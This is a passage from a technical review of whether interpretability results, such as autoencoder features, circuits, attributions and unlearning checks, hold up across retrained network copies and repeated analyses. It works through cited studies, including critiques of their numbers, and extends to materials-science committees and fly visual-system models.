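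The unstable features differ from run to run, but together they cover a similar region of activations. Suppose one autoencoder describes a three-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another might use (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3), which are also perpendicular to one another. Both sets cover the same region, but no direction in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so no feature passes the 0.7 threshold.

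Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence in GPT-2 that unstable features occupy the same region in different runs, although each run divides it into different features. The unstable features occupied about 59 to 65 per cent of the available dimensions, compared with 80 to 81 per cent for the stable ones. Some overlap between runs would occur by chance, since a random subspace with 60 per cent of the dimensions contains on average 60 per cent of any vector's squared length. Stronger evidence came from a classifier that learned to recognize unstable features from the decoder directions of one autoencoder and did almost as well on another.

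### Differences that a rotation removes

Retraining the language model itself may rotate the coordinates of its activations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) examined this in nine public copies of Pythia-70M trained with different seeds. McCann trained an autoencoder on one copy's activations and applied it to those of the others. The score was explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average. The mean score ranged from 0.75 to −2.11 across positions in the network, and at many positions the autoencoder did worse than guessing the average.

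McCann then ran each pair of copies on the same text and found the rotation that brought their activations closest together (orthogonal Procrustes). After this rotation, the scores rose to between 0.85 and 0.99. The rotations were statistically indistinguishable from random ones. McCann concludes that separately trained copies compute the same function in coordinates that differ by a random rotation.

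This conclusion is stronger than the results support, because an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well even if their features differ. McCann also ran the test on small networks that process strings of brackets, where the scores after rotation were 0.976 to 0.990. But random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored 0.94 to 0.98, so a rotation that only lined up the directions of greatest variance could restore most of the score.

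A more demanding test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both copies. In Pythia-70M, the average correlation between a feature's activity in two copies was at most 0.08 before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. Rotation removed some of the differences, but many remained. Individual components also matched imperfectly in the small bracket networks. McCann aligned the weights of each copy with those of a reference copy, but the effects of ablating their components correlated at only 0.52 to 0.69.

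Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. When McCann trained a separate autoencoder on each Pythia copy, the best-matching decoder directions in the middle layers had average cosines of 0.91 to 0.93 without any alignment. Rotating the activations should rotate the decoder directions too, and two random directions in Pythia-70M's 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04. The directions may have matched because the autoencoders started from the same initial weights and stayed close to them. Paulo and Belrose suspect that a shared seed explains similar agreement in a different collection of autoencoders.

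### Traces of training history

Copies can also differ because they were trained on the same data in a different order. Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, trained pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten digits, starting both networks in a pair from the same weights. One trained on the digits 0 to 4 and then 5 to 9, and the other trained on 5 to 9 first. Both then trained on the same balanced set of all ten digits, in the same sequence.

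Mutlu measured the remaining difference between paired networks as 1 minus their CKA averaged over two layers. In 16 of 20 pairs, both networks reached at least 97 per cent accuracy, with a gap of no more than 0.2 percentage points. At that point, these pairs' difference scores averaged 0.139. In a longer experiment with five pairs, the score was 0.190 after 50,000 shared training steps, so the effect of the early order had not faded.

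The networks' behaviour had not fully converged either. After 10,000 shared steps, the two groups of networks had similar accuracy, misclassifying about 1.4 and 1.5 per cent of test images on average, but the members of a pair gave different answers on 2.7 per cent.

The different representations still contained similar information about the digits. Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on one layer of each network, using 500 labelled examples per digit. Their average accuracy differed by only 0.09 percentage points between the two training orders. With 50 examples per digit, the gap was 0.58 points, so training order may affect how easily a classifier learns from the representation.

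A score of 0.139 is hard to interpret without the score for networks trained with the same task order but different seeds. If that score were also about 0.139, changing the task order would have no more effect than changing the seed. If it were 0.05, task order would have a larger effect than the seed.

### Retrained copies as a reference range

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of chosen training examples from a network without retraining it from scratch. Developers usually judge its success by the network's answers. If the aim is to forget one class of images, for example, accuracy on that class should fall to zero. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) also compared the network's internal representation after unlearning with that of a network that never trained on the class.

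One study trained ten image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with one class left out, then computed the centered kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of how similar two networks' internal representations are, between every pair. The range of these values shows how much the networks differ when only the random seed changes. The study then compared unlearned networks with the same ten, and tested an eleventh retrained network as a check. It also reported CKA separately for images of the forgotten class and images of the other classes.

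| Network | Accuracy on forgotten class (%) | CKA, forgotten class | CKA, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range among the ten retrained networks | – | 0.777–0.836 | 0.914–0.936 |
| Eleventh retrained network | 0 | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| Original, trained on all classes | 98.7 | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| Unlearned with SCRUB | 0 | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| Unlearned with Amnesiac | 0 | 0.087 | 0.786 |
| Unlearned with SSD | 0 | 0.603 | 0.897 |
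| Unlearned with POUR-P | 0 | 0.627 | 0.915 |

All four unlearning methods in the table removed the class from the network's answers, but none brought the network's representation of that class into the reference range. A CKA of 0.80 on the removed class is normal for retrained networks, but it would be well outside the range on the other classes. The original network's score on those other classes was within their range, so training on the extra class did not change their representation noticeably more than a new seed would.

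Ten networks give 45 pairs, but the pairs are not independent because each network appears in nine of them. Yong and colleagues therefore resampled the ten networks 10,000 times and recalculated the range each time. They reported a difference if a network fell outside the range in at least 95 per cent of the resamples, no detected difference if it did so in at most 5 per cent, and an inconclusive result otherwise. For the forgotten class, all seven methods they tested fell outside the range in every resample. POUR-P was inconclusive on the other classes, where its CKA was near the edge of the range.

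The test can show that a network has failed to forget, but not that it has succeeded, because a network inside the range may still differ from the retrained ones in some way that CKA does not measure. Results also vary between measures. Yong and colleagues trained a linear classifier on each network's representation to see how well it could recover the forgotten class. The classifier recognized 46.0 per cent of that class's images from the SCRUB network's representation and 45.1 per cent from a retrained network's, compared with 98.2 per cent from the original's. SCRUB therefore looks almost like retraining on this measure but not on CKA. With SVCCA, another measure of similarity between representations, unlearned networks in general looked closer to the retrained one than they did with CKA.

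The width of the range also depends on how the copies vary. The CIFAR-10 networks started from weights pretrained on another set of photographs, CIFAR-100, instead of random weights. If all ten started from the same pretrained weights, the range is probably narrower than it would be for networks trained entirely separately. The narrower range is suitable for judging an unlearned network with the same pretraining, but it would be too strict for comparing networks that don't share it.

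The same method could test whether fine-tuning has changed a head. A researcher would fine-tune several copies in the usual way, match their heads and record the range of similarities. A head in a new network has changed unusually only if its similarity to the reference heads falls outside that range. The matching rule must stay the same throughout, because best-match scores are never lower on average than one-to-one scores and would shift the range upwards.

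### What failure to recur says about the data

If a component appears in one copy of a network but not in another that fits the same data equally well, it is safer to conclude that the data did not determine the component's particular form, such as a single head with a certain attention pattern, than that they did not determine the component at all. The other copy may contain the same component in rotated coordinates, in a neighbouring layer or divided between two heads. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the region covered by several features can recur even when the individual features don't. Larger mechanisms may also recur. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Tigges and colleagues in which high-level mechanisms stayed consistent across stages of training and sizes of model.

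A component's role can vary between retrained copies of a network while every prediction stays the same, so a component's failure to recur doesn't show that the predictions vary too. To find that out, researchers have to compare the copies' answers on new inputs. Sometimes both the components and the predictions vary. Biderman and colleagues describe research in which retrained networks fell into groups that generalized differently, and each group had its own internal mechanism.

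An explanation of one network can be correct even if the component it describes does not recur when the network is retrained. If ablation shows that a head performs some task in a deployed model, that result still holds when a retrained copy lacks the head. Biderman and colleagues point out that researchers who study a phenomenon across seeds implicitly treat seed-specific details as noise. This is reasonable if they want to explain what training on certain data produces. But someone checking the safety of one deployed model also needs to know those details, because they affect what that model does.

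A component can recur even if the data did not determine it. Two heads that spread their attention evenly over all earlier tokens have a similarity of 1 whether or not they have learned anything. The architecture or weight decay can also make copies agree. One way to check is to calculate the same scores for untrained copies and for copies trained on unrelated text. If a head recurs just as reliably in those networks, its recurrence is no evidence that the original data determined it.

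## Is the network unstable, or only the analysis of it?

An explanation of a network can change even when the network has not. Bali and colleagues could not find some heads again in retrained copies, but those copies had different weights. Analysing a single network twice, with different prompts or settings, may also give different answers. Researchers who analyse each retrained copy only once therefore cannot tell whether a difference comes from the network or the analysis. The best evidence about this problem comes from research on circuits, the sets of connected components said to carry out particular computations.

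### How researchers find a circuit

Circuit-finding methods treat a language model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs. Each edge carries one component's output to the input of a later one. GPT-2 small's graph has 32,491 edges.

A common test task is indirect object identification. In "Jessica and Rachel went to the garden. Rachel gave a drink to", the next word should be "Jessica". A corrupted version of the prompt uses other names. The search then has four steps:

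1. Run the model on the clean prompt and on the corrupted one.
2. Score each edge by how much the model's preference for the right answer changes when that edge alone carries its value from the corrupted prompt.
3. Average each edge's score over many pairs of prompts.
4. Keep the edges with the highest scores and discard the rest.

Computing every score exactly requires separate runs of the model for each edge and prompt. Edge attribution patching (EAP) instead approximates the scores by multiplying the difference between an edge's clean and corrupted values by the gradient of the output. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradient over several points between the clean and corrupted prompts.

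The fourth step can turn a small change in a score into a change in the circuit. If the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts equals its mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10 per cent of that mean. An edge whose average score is within about 10 per cent of the cutoff can therefore easily enter or leave the circuit when the prompts change.

### New prompts, different circuits

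In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured this variation without changing any weights. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's exact score across prompts was typically about half the mean. With EAP's approximate scores, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

They then ran EAP-IG repeatedly on indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement and "Greater-Than", in which the model must name a later year than the one in the prompt. They varied the prompts by bootstrapping the dataset 100 times, generating new prompts of the same kind, and paraphrasing.

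They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two 100-edge circuits that share 80 edges have an overlap of 80/120, or 0.67. They also measured circuit error, the fraction of prompts on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

Average overlap was 0.56 for the bootstrap, 0.79 for new prompts and 0.80 for paraphrases. These averages cover different tasks, because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the subject-verb prompts. On the five combinations of model and task that all three tests share, average overlap was 0.43, 0.75 and 0.80, respectively. The much lower bootstrap result is odd, since averages over bootstrap samples should vary about as much as averages over fresh samples of the same size. The datasets may have differed in some other way, such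 as size.

The bootstrap results also differed between models:

| Model | Indirect object: overlap | Indirect object: error | Subject-verb: overlap | Subject-verb: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.11 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

Méloux and colleagues conclude that reliable circuits are much harder to find in more capable models. But the Llama circuits in the table fail to match the full model's output on at least two thirds of prompts, so they are poor explanations whether or not they are stable. The search may have failed on these models, in which case we can infer little about the models' mechanisms from the low overlap.

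Changing the settings had an even larger effect. On Greater-Than, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct gave a 28-edge circuit with one combination of settings and a 10-edge circuit with another. The two circuits had almost equal errors, 0.19 and 0.20, but shared only three edges (an overlap of 0.086).

Some edges do recur. Méloux and colleagues found 330 circuits in GPT-2 small under varied settings, and only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. About half of those 464 edges were in at least 10 per cent of the circuits, and a handful were in more than 80 per cent.

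Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.8 share about 89 per cent of their edges. The researchers also point out that instability does not prove that several circuits explain the behaviour equally well. More prompts would reduce sampling noise, but no number of prompts could distinguish between explanations that fit equally well.

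### Noise in the scores and differences between prompts

Better scoring can remove some of the instability. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) show that EAP-IG can misscore an edge because it averages the gradient evenly along the path between the corrupted and clean prompts, even if the edge's value changes mostly near one end. Suppose an edge with value y contributes y² to the output, and y = α² as α goes from 0 at the corrupted prompt to 1 at the clean one. The edge's true contribution is 1, but its average gradient is 2/3, so EAP-IG scores it 2/3. Their method, CEAP, weights the gradient at each point by how much y changes there, which gives the correct score of 1.

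Wu and colleagues compared the methods on four models with up to 2.8 billion weights, using separate samples of 1,000 prompts. Circuits found with CEAP overlapped at least as much as those found with EAP-IG.

A better estimator does not remove differences between sentence patterns, though. Wu and colleagues found a circuit for each subject-verb prompt in GPT-2 small, and the prompts' templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group and hardly at all between groups. The network seems to use different components for different sentence patterns, so a circuit averaged over all of them depends on how many prompts of each pattern the dataset contains. This variation is real, but it occurs between inputs rather than between trained networks.

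Edges can also change while their combined effect stays nearly the same. *CircuitSteer* (2026) uses circuits to build steering vectors, which are directions added to a model's activations to change its behaviour. On Gemma-2-2B, circuits found from different samples of examples had an average edge overlap of 0.58 on one task and 0.77 on another, but the resulting steering vectors had cosine similarities of 0.97 and 0.90. Each vector averages over many features, so exchanging a few edges makes little difference. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) likewise argues that many sets of edges can have the same measured function. In its experiments, between 16 and 46 per cent of edges appeared in only one sample of the data.

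### Thousands of analyses of one model

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, tested how far a conclusion depends on choices that competent analysts could reasonably make differently. The study covers only GPT-2 small and indirect object identification. It varied seven choices:

- the method for scoring edges
- what replaces an ablated value
- how to corrupt the prompts
- how to measure a circuit's performance
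- the threshold for accepting a circuit
- the wording of the prompts
- the sample of prompts

Every option came from published work. One scoring method crashed, which left 15,840 combinations. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the threshold.

The median overlap between two circuits was 0.04. Mahale then used fixed code to turn each circuit into one of nine claims about which layers dominate and how widely the circuit spreads. Two randomly chosen analyses led to different claims 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common claim, from 41.1 per cent of analyses, was that the circuit is widely distributed and dominated by early layers. Another 28.5 per cent found a sparse circuit dominated by late layers.

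Mahale considers these two claims contradictory, but they may partly describe circuits of different sizes. The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, nearly a third of the graph. If the few strongest edges are in late layers and many weaker ones are in early layers, each claim could be right for the circuits it describes.

To allow for size, Mahale compared analyses only with others that selected the same number of edges, and did the same for randomly chosen edges. The claims then differed in 27.5 per cent of pairs for discovered circuits and 42.3 per cent for random ones. The circuits therefore contain some information about the network, although the advantage depends on size:

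| Edges in circuit | Discovered circuits: pairs with different claims (%) | Random circuits: pairs with different claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 73 |
| 100 | 58 | 66 |
| 500 | 43 | 14 |
| 2,000 | 57 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

Random circuits with 1,000 or more edges touch every head and MLP, so they all lead to the same claim. Their perfect agreement comes from how the code assigns claims. The overall figures also depend heavily on the smallest circuits, because just over half of the same-size pairs consist of 10-edge circuits.

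No single choice explains the disagreement. The choice of performance measure had the most influence, but claims still differed in 59.4 per cent of pairs when all analyses used the same measure. Using the same sample of prompts barely changed how often claims differed.

Mahale also tested whether the circuits were interchangeable by comparing which prompts each answered correctly. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 per cent of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.015, where 1 is perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not different descriptions of one mechanism. This does not show that GPT-2 small has many mechanisms for the task, because the least accurate circuits answered only about half of the prompts correctly and so do not explain how the full model succeeds.

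### A stable circuit is not necessarily correct

One response to this instability is to repeat the search and keep only the components that nearly always appear. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, do this as follows:

1. Delete each example from the dataset with probability p.
2. Run an ordinary circuit-finding method on the remaining examples.
3. Repeat 1,000 times and record the fraction of runs that select each component.
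4. Include a component if this fraction is reliably above a threshold τ, such as 0.95.

The method comes with a guarantee against changes to the dataset. If someone replaces r examples, a random draw leaves out all of them with probability pʳ, and in those draws the replacement has no effect. The fraction of runs that select a component can therefore fall by at most 1 − pʳ. If it began above τ, it stays above one half as long as

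r ≤ log(1.5 − τ)/log p.

For photographs, Anani and colleagues mainly used τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, which protects against one change. In some language tests, they used p = 0.99 and protected against up to 59 changes. But with p = 0.99 and 100 prompts, each draw contains one prompt on average, and about 37 per cent of draws contain none.

Anani and colleagues state that the certified circuit stays the same after the permitted changes, but they prove only that a majority of runs still select each included component. Suppose a component appears in every run. Someone then swaps in a photograph, and the search drops the component whenever the sample includes that photograph. With p = 0.6, the component now appears in 60 per cent of runs, which is a majority but less than the 0.95 needed to stay in the circuit.

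When Anani and colleagues repeated the whole procedure 40 times on each of 100 classes of photographs, the average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.973. Only the random deletions changed between runs, not the network or the photographs. With 1,000 draws per run, a fraction near 0.95 has a standard error of 0.007, so we should expect high overlap. This result shows that the procedure is repeatable, but not that retrained networks would have the same circuit.

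Repeatability is also no proof of correctness, since a method that returned the same 100 edges for every network would have an overlap of 1. As evidence that their circuits are better, Anani and colleagues report that they classify more photographs correctly:

| Photographs | Full network (%) | Ordinary circuits (%) | Certified circuits (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78 | 83 | 95 |
| ImageNet-A, chosen to fool classifiers | 7 | 60 | 94 |

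But a circuit that is right where the full network is wrong does not reproduce the network's behaviour. Each circuit is also tested only on photographs of its own class, so a crocodile circuit that always answered "crocodile" would get a perfect score. The results for GPT-2 small are better evidence. On the standard versions of three language tasks, the full model and both kinds of circuit answered every test prompt correctly, and the certified circuits had 38 to 75 per cent fewer edges.

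Discarding unstable components can also remove necessary ones. Suppose two attention heads can do the same job, and the search selects one in half of the runs and the other in the rest. Neither is selected often enough to be kept, so the circuit consistently omits a step that the network needs.

### Averaging explanations across networks

Researchers have also tried to stabilize attributions, which score how much each input feature influences a prediction. A simple example is the gradient of the output with respect to the feature. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the initial weights. On HELOC, a dataset about home-equity loans, pairs of networks almost never had the same five most influential features with the same directions of influence.

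They therefore combined several networks into an ensemble and explained its average output. To get more networks without training each from scratch, they added random noise to the weights of the trained ones. They also connected pairs of trained networks, with weights ω₁ and ω₂, by a curve:

φ(t) = (1 − t)²ω₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²ω₂, for t between 0 and 1.

Training adjusts θ to keep the loss low along the whole curve, so every value of t gives a usable network. The table shows how often two ensembles, each built from four trained networks, agreed fully on the top five features in HELOC. The attributions come from SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly altered inputs.

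| What is explained | Full agreement (%) |
|---|---|
| A single network | 6 |
| Four trained networks | 25 |
| Four networks plus perturbed versions | 43 |
| Four networks plus versions along connecting curves | 39 |
| Both additions | 55 |

As Ley and colleagues increased the noise, agreement could keep rising even while test accuracy fell. They therefore chose noise levels that reduced accuracy by no more than 1 per cent.

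Averaging also changes what the attribution explains. In the two-weight model, the gradient of a solution is (1 + s, 1 − s), where s depends on the seed. If s averages zero across seeds, every large ensemble has a gradient close to (1, 1), even though the data don't determine s. That attribution is correct if the user deploys the ensemble, but it may be wrong for an individual network in it.

### Searching for a different explanation

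Chak and Anderson (2026), in *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets*, deliberately look for alternative explanations instead of averaging over them. They trained ten networks on METABRIC, a breast-cancer dataset, and ranked the genes in each network by the size of their input weights. Nine genes were in the top 25 of all ten networks, which might suggest that these genes stand out in the data.

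Chak and Anderson then trained three more networks in sequence, adding a penalty when a gene from an earlier network's top 25 also ranked highly in the new one. No gene appeared in more than one of the three new lists, so each of the nine recurring genes was missing from at least two of them. Test accuracy was 82.2, 78.2 and 80.6 per cent, within the ordinary networks' range of 77.5 to 83.6 per cent.

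The third network is a doubtful alternative because its sparsity loss, which training was also meant to keep low, was about seven times the usual value. But the first two alone show that no gene had to be in the top 25. Ten retrained copies did not reveal this because ordinary training kept returning to the same nine genes. Of the 75 genes in the new lists, 26 had appeared in at least one ordinary network's top 25, although Chak and Anderson describe the new lists as entirely disjoint from those of the ordinary networks.

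The ranking may also be misleading, because rescaling a ReLU unit can make the genes it uses look more important without changing any prediction. Replacing each gene's values with their average and measuring the loss of accuracy would show more directly whether the networks rely on different genes.

### Separating the two sources of variation

Researchers can train several copies of a network and analyse each one repeatedly to separate differences between the networks from noise in the analysis. Méloux, Mahale, Anani and their colleagues all analysed existing networks, so their results describe only the analysis. The measured quantity must mean the same thing in every copy. For example, it could be the share of a circuit's edges that begin in the early layers, but not the importance of head 5, which may have a different role in each copy.

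Let xᵢⱼ be the result of analysis j on network i:

xᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ.

Here μ is the overall average, aᵢ is the amount by which network i truly differs from it, and eᵢⱼ is the error of a single analysis. Averaging R analyses of one network leaves aᵢ unchanged but divides the variance of the error by R. Therefore

variance between networks = variance of network means − (variance within networks)/R.

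Suppose researchers analyse 10 networks five times each. If the variance of the network means is 0.04 and the variance among analyses of the same network is 0.05, the estimated variance between networks is 0.04 − 0.05/5 = 0.03. With only one analysis per network, they would expect a total variance of 0.03 + 0.05 = 0.08. They might attribute all of it to retraining, although less than half comes from differences between the networks. If the estimate is zero or negative, they have found no difference between networks beyond the noise of the analysis.

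Ten networks give only a rough estimate of the variance between networks. If the network means are normally distributed, the 95 per cent interval for the variance of these means runs from about 0.02 to 0.13, so the variance between networks could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.12. Training more networks would narrow this range much more than repeating the analysis on the same ten.

The formula also requires fresh prompts for every analysis. If all the networks receive the same five sets of prompts, an unusual set shifts every network's result in the same direction. This raises the variance within networks but not the variance of their means, so the subtraction removes too much.

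Circuits need a different comparison because a circuit is a set of edges, not a single number. After matching components across networks, researchers can compare the average overlap between analyses of the same network with the average overlap between analyses of different networks. Five analyses of each of 10 networks give 100 same-network pairs and 1,125 different-network pairs. If the two averages are about equal, retraining has added no visible variation. If overlap is much lower between networks, either the circuits differ or the matching has failed.

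Neither calculation measures the effect of a setting that never changes. If every analysis replaces ablated outputs with zero, for example, the results don't show what would happen with average outputs. To measure that effect, researchers can repeat the calculation under each reasonable setting. If one copy seems to rely more on early layers than another under zero ablation, but less under average ablation, the apparent difference depends on the ablation method.

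## How can a diagnosis be tested?

Repeated analysis can show that copies of a network really differ, but not why. The training data may constrain some part of the network poorly, or training may have stopped too early. To find out which, researchers can add data that should constrain that part, retrain the copies, and check whether they now differ less there but not elsewhere.

### What the test predicts

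A third weight lets the two-weight model show both halves of this test. Let the output be w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, and let the only training example be (1, 1, 0) with target 2. The data now leave both w₁ − w₂ and w₃ open. If each initial weight has a standard deviation of 1, the predictions of retrained copies have these standard deviations:

| Input | Original data | After adding an observation at (1, −1, 0) | After adding an observation at (2, 2, 0) |
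|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 1.41 | 0 | 1.41 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 1.73 | 1 | 1.73 |

The observation at (1, −1, 0) removes the disagreement there but has no effect at (0, 0, 1), where the prediction depends only on w₃. The observation at (2, 2, 0) changes nothing, because it constrains only w₁ + w₂, which the data already determine. If the spread at (0, 0, 1) also fell, something other than the new observations, such as a change in weight decay, must have caused it.

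We can also predict how far the spread should fall. As before, let Px be the part of an input x that is perpendicular to all the training inputs. A noiseless observation at z removes the fraction

(Px·Pz)² / (‖Px‖² ‖Pz‖²)

of the variance at x. This is the squared cosine of the angle between Px and Pz. For x = (1, −1, 1) and z = (1, −1, 0), it equals 4/(3 × 2), or two thirds, so the variance falls from 3 to 1. In a neural network, the gradients of the predictions take the place of the inputs, and the formula is only approximate because gradients change during training. It still gives researchers a prediction to write down before they retrain anything.

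### More of the same data may never help

Epistemic uncertainty is often defined as the uncertainty that more data can remove. Young shows with a simple example that whether more data can remove it depends on where the data come from. The example has two regions, X = 0 and X = 1, and a hidden coin flip J. In region 0, every label is a fresh coin flip unrelated to J, while in region 1 the label equals J. All the training data come from region 0, and the task is to predict a label in region 1.

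A million examples from region 0 contain no information about J, so the uncertainty about the label in region 1 stays at one bit. A single observation from region 1 reduces it to zero.

If labels in region 1 match J only 90 per cent of the time, the epistemic uncertainty starts at 0.53 bits, as in the earlier example with the hidden coin flip. On average, it falls to 0.21 bits after one observation from region 1, 0.12 after two and 0.06 after three. It stays at 0.53 bits however many observations come from region 0.

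Real datasets may include a few examples from the rare region. Suppose one ordinary example in a thousand comes from region 1. A new batch of 100 examples then has about a 10 per cent chance of including any, and a batch of about 3,000 has a 95 per cent chance. A modest amount of ordinary data may therefore fail to reduce the uncertainty even though a much larger amount would reduce it.

More data from a familiar region can even increase uncertainty outside it. In another of Young's examples, two hypotheses make identical predictions within the sampled range but disagree about how much the function varies beyond it. More data within the range make each hypothesis's prediction just outside it more precise. The two predictions then overlap less, so the outcome there depends more on which hypothesis is true. In simulations, average epistemic uncertainty rose from 0.0115 nats with 2 observations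 to 0.0145 nats with 32.

One way to test a diagnosis that data from the sampled region cannot distinguish the hypotheses is to collect more of those data. If the diagnosis is right, they should never reduce the epistemic uncertainty on average, so a statistically significant fall shows that it is wrong. Young ran this test ten times on a problem where the diagnosis was true and ten times on one where it was false. The test rejected the diagnosis every time it was false and never when it was true. Finding no fall is weaker evidence that the diagnosis is right, because the uncertainty might be falling too slowly to detect.

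Young could calculate the true epistemic uncertainty because the simulations specified every possible hypothesis. With real networks, researchers can only estimate it from the spread among copies, which can be close to zero when all the copies learn the same hedged prediction. Researchers should therefore also compare the predictions with new outcomes.

### Committees that choose new calculations

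Simulations of materials suit this approach because researchers can compute a reference answer for a new input if they spend the computing time. An interatomic potential is a function that gives the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them. Quantum calculations give these values accurately but are too slow to repeat at every step of a long simulation, so researchers train networks to serve as potentials by reproducing the quantum results. They use an ensemble, which they call a committee, to decide which arrangements need new quantum calculations.

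Bidoggia, Manko and colleagues (2025), in *AiiDA-TrainsPot*, automated the whole process:

1. Start with a few structures and generate about a thousand variants, for example by displacing atoms, removing them or stretching the crystal.
2. Calculate the energy, forces and stress of each variant with density functional theory, a standard quantum method.
3. Train several networks on the results, changing only the seed.
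4. Use one of the networks to simulate moving atoms at various temperatures and pressures, and save arrangements at regular intervals.
5. Compute the standard deviation of the networks' predictions for each saved arrangement.
6. Run quantum calculations on the arrangements with the most disagreement, add them to the dataset and return to step 3. Stop when the errors fall below set tolerances.

The default error tolerances are 1 meV per atom for energy, 100 meV/Å for forces and 1 meV/Å³ for stress. (A meV is a thousandth of an electronvolt, a unit of energy, and an Å is a ten-billionth of a metre.) The error is unknown for a new arrangement, so in each round Bidoggia and colleagues fit a line relating disagreement to error on arrangements with known answers, and use it to convert each tolerance into a threshold for disagreement. For example, if force errors were typically twice the disagreement,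 the threshold for forces would be 50 meV/Å.

Let D be the standard deviation of M predictions of an energy, and let ε be their root-mean-square error, which is how Bidoggia and colleagues define the committee's error. Expanding the squares gives

ε² = D² + (average prediction − true value)².

The error ε can never be smaller than the disagreement D, so strong disagreement guarantees that at least some of the networks are wrong. Networks that disagree little can still be wrong, because the second term is the error they share. The formula also builds in some correlation between D and ε, so comparing D with the error of the average prediction would be a stricter test of whether disagreement identifies unreliable predictions.

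*Committee neural network potentials control generalization errors and enable active learning* (Schran, Brezina and Marsalek, 2020) had earlier used the same approach for water. It trained eight networks on a few arrangements of 64 water molecules, then repeatedly added the arrangements on which the networks disagreed most. After seven rounds, the networks disagreed less and their average prediction was closer to the quantum calculations. The final committee of networks needed only 814 quantum calculations to simulate liquid water, several forms of ice and the surface between water and air.

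Schran and colleagues chose arrangements by how much the networks disagreed about forces, rather than about total energy. Adding a constant to every energy leaves the forces unchanged, so networks can disagree about energies without disagreeing about how atoms move. All eight networks used the same numerical description of each atom's surroundings. Computing this description takes most of the time, so sharing it keeps the committee fast. But if two arrangements have the same description, every network must give them the same energy, even if their true energies differ.

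Adding random arrangements would usually reduce disagreement, so a fall in disagreement alone does not show that the committee's selections were good. They should be compared with an equal number of random additions, as Madras and colleagues did when they selected pictures of digits and clothing.

### Measuring one part to settle another

New data can also be measurements of a network's internal parts. In the two-weight model, the training example fixes w₁ + w₂ at 2, so if w₁ is measured as 1.3, w₂ must be 0.7. Neuroscientists can use the same reasoning when they know how a brain circuit is wired but not how its neurons behave.

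In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) built an artificial network with the wiring of the fruit fly's motion-detecting circuits. It has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. Neurons of the same type share properties, which leaves only 734 unknown numbers, such as how quickly each type responds and how strong each kind of connection is. The researchers trained 50 copies to estimate motion in film clips, without recordings of real neurons, and then compared the copies with recordings from 26 earlier studies.

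Some properties were the same in nearly all the copies. Biologists had established whether 32 of the cell types respond more to increases or decreases in light, and the median of the ten best copies was right for all 32. Copies with the same wiring but random values for the unknown numbers also predicted this preference well, but they predicted responses to the direction of motion poorly. Accurate predictions of those responses therefore depend on training as well as wiring.

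Training left the direction preferred by one cell type, T4c, open. The 50 copies fell into three groups:

| Response of T4c | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Prefers upward motion, as in real flies | 5.297 |
| Prefers downward motion | 5.316 |
| No preferred direction | 5.357 |

The downward group's error was only 0.4 per cent higher than the upward group's, so performance on the task barely distinguishes them. The groups also differed in two cell types that send signals to T4c. In the upward group, Mi4 preferred increases in light and Mi9 preferred decreases, and in the downward group these preferences were reversed. When Lappalainen and colleagues kept only the copies whose T4c cells preferred the direction measured in real T4c cells, those copies also had the preferences measured in real Mi4 and Mi9 cells.

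This is close to an ideal test, because the copies provided the alternatives, one measurement distinguished between them, and separate measurements confirmed the resulting predictions for other cells. But biologists already knew all these answers. Testing a prediction about cells they have not yet measured would be more demanding. One such prediction is that a cell type called TmY3 may detect motion through a separate pathway, as the copies suggest.

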